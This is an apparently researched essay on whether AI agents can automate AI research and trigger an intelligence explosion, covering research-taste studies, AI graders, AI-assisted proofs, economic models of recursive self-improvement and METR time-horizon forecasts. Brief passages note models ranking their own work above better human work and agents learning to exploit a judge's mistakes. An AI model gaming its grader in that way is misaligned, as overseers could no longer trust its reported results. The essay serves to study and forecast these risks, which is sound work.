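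Hiding the score therefore seems to hurt, but halving a good researcher's speed wouldn't normally turn the work into a strong reject. The TasteVal tasks also came with a fixed goal and a rule for deciding which of two results was better, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and whether their evidence was good enough. Jaffe and Sherburn also saw a mild form of this weakness in judging evidence. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

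The two studies also set different standards. TasteVal gives credit for partial progress, so a model that quickly finds a decent method scores well. A conference paper needs a result that is new to the field, and Epoch needs work that it can publish.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 submissions by how original they were. It labelled none of them "Invented", meaning that at least one component was not in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% changed one. People and AI could both do well on tasks like these without inventing anything, so the result doesn't prove that agents only recombine what they know, or show whether people or AI would be better at inventing.

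This supports Greenblatt's view that a lot of AI research consists of competent experiments and accumulated small gains. An agent could speed up that part of the work without being able to do what Kirgis and colleagues asked. It is unclear how much of a leading company's research is of that kind, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know either.

### Whether AI can grade open-ended work

If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, companies could use it as a checker and train agents on open-ended questions much as they train them on mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that this might work. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents were apparently better at criticising research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything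 would have done just as well.

Epoch's November test was less encouraging, because the models ranked their own work above better work by people. A model trained on such rankings would learn to produce more of what models already produce.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Anthropic built a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to choose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Suppose a judge with that accuracy runs a knockout contest among eight drafts. The best draft has to win three comparisons, so its chance of winning the contest is 0.77³, or about 46%.

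This is far better than picking a draft at random, which has a 12.5% chance, so a company could use a judge like that for training. But the agent would learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including work it rates highly by mistake. Checking proofs in Lean doesn't have this weakness. Training on open-ended work will probably bring progress, as Greenblatt says it already has for essays, but the successes of reinforcement learning in mathematics are a poor guide to how fast that progress will be.

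### Learning unfamiliar games

Games can test whether a model learns quickly in unfamiliar situations, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which Park and colleagues used for their teams of agents, are an example. Many sceptics expected models to take longer to do well on this sort of test than on tests of knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra soon scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second figure matters more, because a player with enough moves could also get a high completion rate by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra worked out logical rules for each game and invented a shorthand to keep track of it.

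GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The higher score shows that, despite Byrnes's doubts, the model can work with new concepts that exist only in its context, at least when they are the rules of a small game. But its notes did not preserve everything it had understood, and an agent on a project lasting months would have to rely on notes or something like them.

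A harder test of learning is whether an agent gets better with practice. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours per session. In early experiments, the models' scores stayed roughly flat. The models tried few of the available card decks and struggled even with a strategy guide. Kirgis and colleagues cited this failure to support their own findings.

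That support has since weakened. Epoch AI now reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have played better than the median human on average, and occasionally as well as the top human players. The change shows how quickly a conclusion about "AI agents" can go out of date, but a high average doesn't establish that the models learn from practice, because a better model may play its first game better. Within six months, models also went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards, to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. People have written a great deal about that game, so it is a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks than ARC-AGI-3.

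These results count against the claim that models can only handle problems close to their training data. They fit better with a narrower claim, that models have trouble when they can't quickly find out whether a guess was right. A player learns fairly soon whether a guess about a game's rules was right, but neither of Kirgis's research questions provided that kind of feedback.

### New ideas in the 2026 proofs

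The proofs of November 2026 are more direct evidence of whether agents can come up with ideas. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

Most of the original seventeen million lines were evidently not essential to the argument, since a version posted five days later had only 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even that version is far too long for blind search to have found, so the length of the original is not a sign of brute force.

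It is harder to say how much of the guidance came from Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So an expert helped choose the approach, and Claude did at least the last part of the work better than he could. The proof shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, but it is less clear evidence that an AI would have chosen the same approach by itself.

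A result in computer science three days later is easier to interpret. A *minimum spanning tree* is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links about doubles the work. Computer scientists already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices. Their methods without randomness came very close to linear time, but for decades nobody had found one that reached it.

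Aaronson discusses a paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the model's output. Researchers usually gain from claiming a paper's ideas as their own, so there is good reason to believe them.

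So it is false that agents only search, if that means people have to supply the ideas. A checker only tests ideas, and in this case the model came up with the good ones. The agent may still have found them by trying many possibilities and discarding most of them, but mathematicians do that too, and we still count what they come up with as ideas.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what its base model could already do. If that holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, its base model already had some chance, however small, of producing the main ideas for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A limit that high gives little reason to expect AI to stop short of the best human researchers.

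The two results do not refute a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. People had stated both problems precisely long before AI worked on them, and a wrong answer to either would have failed a check. Neither result shows that an agent can decide which question is worth asking, or tell that a disappointing experiment was badly designed, which is where Kirgis's agents failed. Both results came from newer models than those agents used, so repeating that study with GPT-6.2 Astra would be a fairer test of what current agents can do.

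Benson-Tilsen's test was whether mathematicians would start taking concepts from models and building theories on them. Khanna and his colleagues have done the first half by taking a model's ideas and making them clear enough for others to use. After only a few weeks, it is too early to know whether anyone will build a theory on those ideas or whether they were useful only for this one problem.

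## Whether automated AI research speeds up enough to feed itself

An agent that finds a good idea in AI research can help build a better agent, which should find the next idea sooner. But the next idea may be harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. Most estimates of which effect is stronger start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

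### A race between two exponents

Let A be the quality of AI software. The usual measure is how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard, so if they need a third as much as last year, A has tripled. Let R be research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. In Jones's model,

*growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β*

where c is a constant. The parallel exponent λ is the one that describes how much a swarm gains from extra agents. The other exponent, β, describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms.

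With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows. Automation can change this because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If research effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates when λ is greater than β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

Suppose λ is 0.6, which is within the range that Ord's figures on swarms imply, and the first doubling takes six months.

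| | β = 1 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 1.3 times | 0.87 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6 years | 7 weeks |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 23 years | just under 3 years |

With β at 0.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that quality becomes infinite after about 46 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this. Something the model leaves out must therefore take over before then. He also points out that A measures efficiency. More efficient software gives a company more AI workers but not cleverer ones, so he calls the result a "labour explosion".

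Automation could also cause a burst of fast progress even if λ is less than β. Suppose a company goes overnight from 1,000 human researchers to the equivalent of a million. With λ at 0.6, progress speeds up 63-fold, so a doubling that would have taken six months takes three days. Even with β at 1, the company would get its thousandfold improvement in four and a half months, although each doubling would take longer than the last. This example is far too optimistic because it ignores every limit except the difficulty of finding ideas. But it shows that Patel could be right that automation will compress a lot of progress into one year, even if progress then slowed down.

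### Estimating the ratio

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort also grows steadily, then R^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year and quality quadruples, the ratio is 2, which is above the threshold of 1 that an explosion must exceed.

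Davidson and Eth argued in 2025 that the ratio could well be above 1. In a follow-up with Tom Houlden that year, Davidson put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. He gave about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, measured research effort in two ways. When they counted published papers, their central estimates of the ratio were above 1 for computer vision, game-playing AI and language models, all with very wide ranges. They also used OpenAI's growth, estimating that each year its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. With computing power counted as two-thirds of research effort, those figures give a lower ratio of about 0.96.

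Both measures leave out a lot of research. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a measure based on language papers misses some of the research behind these models. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so counting it would raise the ratio.

A more serious difficulty is that automation multiplies researchers but not chips. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the ratio falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

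### Whether thinking can replace chips

A skilled researcher might learn as much from one small experiment as a careless one learns from ten large ones. But some ideas may work only in very large models, and testing those requires large experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence on whether researchers can make up for limited computing power. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024.

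Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that suggests it is a good substitute for researchers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. In the first version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when computing became 1% cheaper relative to pay, companies used about 2.6% more of it per researcher.

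In the other version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

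If researchers and chips matter equally at first, and a company multiplies its researchers by a million without buying any chips, research effort rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2 but less than doubles when σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, a software-only intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because an explosion would then have been possible with human researchers alone.

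Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The error would matter little if the assumed ratio were off by the same factor every year. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the true ratio changed a lot, the version based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

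Some newer evidence suggests that chips are scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for a major kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for those chips. This doesn't establish how far better ideas could make up for having fewer chips.

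### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all.

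AI then has to improve in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a company gets from each chip on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli's model is a less strict version of Amdahl's law. Under Amdahl's law, if AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited chips, research can go at most twice as fast. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, so people can do less of the slow tasks and more of the fast ones. With the amount of substitution he assumes, the limit rises from about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks to about 370-fold when it can do 90%.

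An explosion in this model requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22). When he ran simulations across the uncertainty in his inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of them.

The estimate for capability may be too high because it comes from METR's time horizons, and many of the tasks behind those are software jobs with clear answers. Agents struggle with open-ended research, which suggests that the hardest research tasks may take longer to automate. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments and for training new models, so his calculation can't rule out the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. The even chance he finds is better read as an estimate that doesn't yet account for those chips.

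### Work that has to wait its turn

Jones's model also allows a company to progress as fast as it likes if it has enough researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test some improvements before they can design the next ones. Copies of one AI model also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

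He therefore limits how much research effort a company can use at once, with better tools raising the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the earlier condition on λ and β still decides the outcome. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than software improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he says hardly anybody has studied how fast the limit rises.

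Ord focuses on how long it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps build, which he calls the *generation time*. In Jones's model, every small improvement starts helping immediately, but in reality a company may have to spend months training a new model before that model can do any research.

One of his examples comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Progress stops accelerating, although computers still get 16 times faster every year.

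Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Agents can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but gains from that alone would soon run out. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows for delays. Its threshold for an explosion depends on the whole research system, including people and chips, rather than on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence.

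These delays are a strong reason to doubt an explosion within days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that progress could be dangerously fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### What the companies have measured

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. For every working day of human labour, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time. As recently as May, agents ran for less total time than people worked. Because the ratio measures only running time, it doesn't mean that agents were doing three times as much useful work as people.

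The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't explain the whole increase. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. Success rates had risen, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed somebody to step in at least once. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures on code and experiments.

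Anthropic's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, have the same problem. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

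Anthropic also compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview's choice was better than the human's 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 Claude models. This is more relevant than the amount of code, because many sceptics expected humans to keep choosing the next step. But better next steps don't necessarily make a better research programme, and TasteVal's agents also chose experiments well when the goal was fixed.

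### Naam's calculation

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He used Cunningham and colleagues' model and OpenAI's data, in which a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher came with only a 1.6-fold rise in experiments.

The model multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is more than 1:

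*return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software quality*

Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity, the ratio λ/β, at 1 because software quality and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, requires software to improve by about 15%. So for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

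They then compared this threshold with what had happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff thought, the gain was about 9% per point.

The same method can show what other measures of the speed-up would imply:

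| Measure | Rise in research effort | Gain per point | Compared with the 15% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6-fold | 3% | about a fifth |
| METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled | 3.2-fold | 7% | just under half |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4-fold | 9% | just over half |

The middle row assumes that λ is 0.6, so effort has to rise 3.2-fold to double progress, and that AI deserves all the credit. The 16 points also only roughly match OpenAI's models or Anthropic's newer ones. Still, the top row implies a loop about five times too weak to feed itself, the milder end of Naam's range. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on measuring research by the number of experiments.

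This measure is doubtful because it ignores any improvement in the experiments themselves. If agents had made each experiment twice as informative, the 1.6-fold rise would be equivalent to a 3.2-fold rise, the same as in METR's row. On the other hand, some of the rise came from OpenAI's extra chips, so AI accounts for only part of the 1.6-fold rise.

The 124-fold rise in tokens is even less useful here, because it measures how much more researchers used AI, while the feedback loop depends on how much improving the model adds to research.

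All three rows are also averages over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a lot. Suppose research became twice as productive over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The gain would be about 6% per point at first and 19% at the end, so the loop would already be above the threshold even though the average was only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. That possibility is the biggest weakness in using past averages to argue that an explosion isn't near.

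Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasted, because AI may improve some parts of training and not others. If two stages of training cost the same and agents make one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other stage. The acceleration could also make AI much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

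The threshold also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips help build even better models. This makes the whole loop stronger than the software part alone, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

Naam writes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Two researchers who wrote the model he uses describe the numbers in their note as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR, 2026). The evidence supports Naam's view that the loop was too weak on average in the recent past, but it doesn't support much confidence that the loop is still five to ten times too weak.

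### How fast the algorithms are improving

The 15% threshold also depends on how quickly software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, though these don't all measure the same thing. If software improves 10-fold a year while research effort triples, the ratio λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The gain that Anthropic's staff reported would then be enough to meet it. If software improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%.

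The results of Tadepalli's simulations depend on the same number. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improved, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

The number is hard to measure because outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtraction. They estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra computing power and credit the rest to better algorithms, so overestimating the computing power leads them to underestimate algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so algorithms may recently have improved faster or more slowly than published estimates.

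Even if algorithms were improving very quickly, the ratio might not be above 1, because research effort may also have grown faster than outsiders thought. If software improved 10-fold and effort also rose 10-fold, the ratio would be 1. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing much faster than it used to.

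Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and software quality. If computing power is 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

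If real algorithms are at all like this, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. A more hopeful possible explanation is that companies found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models and looked for them. Researchers who couldn't get more chips might look for a different kind.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

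Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records and should now run experiments. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much progress each team makes. This would directly test what Whitfill and Wu had to infer from prices and pay.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both the number of researchers and the computing power, perhaps with agents in place of people to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If they answered that doubling the researchers would add 5% and doubling the chips 60%, a sudden supply of automated researchers would be much less valuable than it sounds. Managers could be wrong, but they choose between researchers and chips every time they plan a budget.

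A company could also measure the gain per point that Naam's argument needs by giving some teams a new model while others keep its predecessor. But research output varies enormously from one team to another, so an experiment with a few dozen teams might not reliably distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% one.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model faster. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work and how much improved coordination tools help. The results would also provide a value of λ for AI research itself.

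Another group of experiments would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most progress turned out to come from data, although AI might learn to produce good data too.

AI companies could supply some of the most useful numbers without running any experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs combined. Companies know how much computing power each of their models took to train. They also know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and agents, which outsiders can only guess. Ord would like governments to consider making the leading companies report how long each round of the loop takes.

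Even good measurements may not settle the matter. Ord shows that a limited stretch of data can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the loop may weaken or strengthen later. Small measurement errors also matter a great deal near the threshold, where several current estimates are. Only a few companies have enough chips to test whether an improvement that works in a small model also works in the largest ones.

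## What forecasters predict, and how forecasts have fared

Forecasters can't wait for experiments like these, so many of them extend an existing trend. The most popular is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has grown steadily enough that people use it to predict when agents will manage tasks that take a person a year.

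### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes an average of the successful attempts. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the task length at which p is 80%, which is one hour in this example.

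The hours in a time horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours, and it might still fail at one that takes a person ten minutes.

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, agents would handle many month-long software tasks within five years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks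 with checkable answers.

The November report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By January the newest models failed so few of METR's tasks that it was hard to find the task length at which they succeed half the time. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. The figures for individual models are therefore very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

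The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same proportion, every model's horizon rises by that proportion and the growth rate stays the same. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

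ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and recent models have improved even faster than the chart shows.

### Reading dates off the trend

A horizon of 27 hours has to double log₂(T/27) times to reach T hours. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| | One-month task | One-year task |
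|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| If each takes 3.6 months | 9 to 10 months (autumn 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| If each takes 7 months | 18 months (mid-2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The slower pace could well return. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that it would in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company can multiply a small amount of computing power by ten much more easily than a large amount. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

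Even if the faster pace continues, agents would not succeed at month-long tasks half the time until autumn 2027. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, so an 80% success rate would take another seven to nine months. If b is 1, a 99% success rate would come about two years after the 50% rate. The curve is least trustworthy that far from the data, but a company would need roughly that success rate to stop checking its agents' work.

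The trend is also weak evidence of how models perform on tasks that are hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to them.

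The time horizon also leaves out cost. An agent that did a month's work for ten times a person's salary would still extend the horizon, though few companies would want to use it. Agents have been cheap on tasks of a few hours, but may not be on much longer ones.

Perhaps the biggest omission is the difference between long tasks and hard ones. Translating a thousand-page manual takes a person months, but the last page is no harder than the first. General relativity took Einstein years because he had to find ideas that nobody had thought of before. An agent could have a very long horizon on work like translation and still be unable to do work like Einstein's. METR's tasks also have to make sense to an outsider who starts from the instructions, whereas a new employee may spend the first month learning how the company works.

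Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Nobody can say whether raising the time horizon from 100 to 200 hours is as big an improvement as raising it from one hour to two. This is a good reason not to treat an exponential rise in hours as an exponential rise in intelligence. The trend can still be used to predict future time horizons, and it has done so fairly well.

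### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own agents. Extrapolating METR's chart gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

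Naam is right to distrust that extrapolation. In November, METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, so an 80% horizon of nearly 27 hours two months earlier looks several times too long. But the result depends heavily on his choice of the 80% point.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives enough of OpenAI's data to check this. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, compared with 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw METR's curve through them, we get these rough horizons:

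| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 55 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the old trend.

One explanation is that some real requests fail however short they are, because the instructions are vague or the agent lacks access to something it needs. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could exceed an 80% success rate, even on one-minute tasks. Naam discusses impossible tasks, among other objections, in an addendum. Success also depends on the kind of work, not just its length. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

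At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's two hours and twenty minutes. At METR's pace, a 12-fold gap equals about a year's progress, so AI performance on real work may be only a year or so behind performance on the tests. That is much less reassuring than a 133-fold gap. The lag would grow if performance kept improving more slowly on real work than on the tests.

### Forecasts of different things

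*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of the year. Many readers took this as a firm prediction. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, but that by the time the group was writing, he saw it as an illustration of how early things might happen.

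In a forecast from early 2026 that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. He thought 2028 was the single most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and he considers that a better summary than "four years".

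In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that Lifland and colleagues' forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic convinced all of them that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They infer from METR's study that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4% chance. They published the revision in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

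Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute would count this as achieved once most of the panel agreed that such AI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did.

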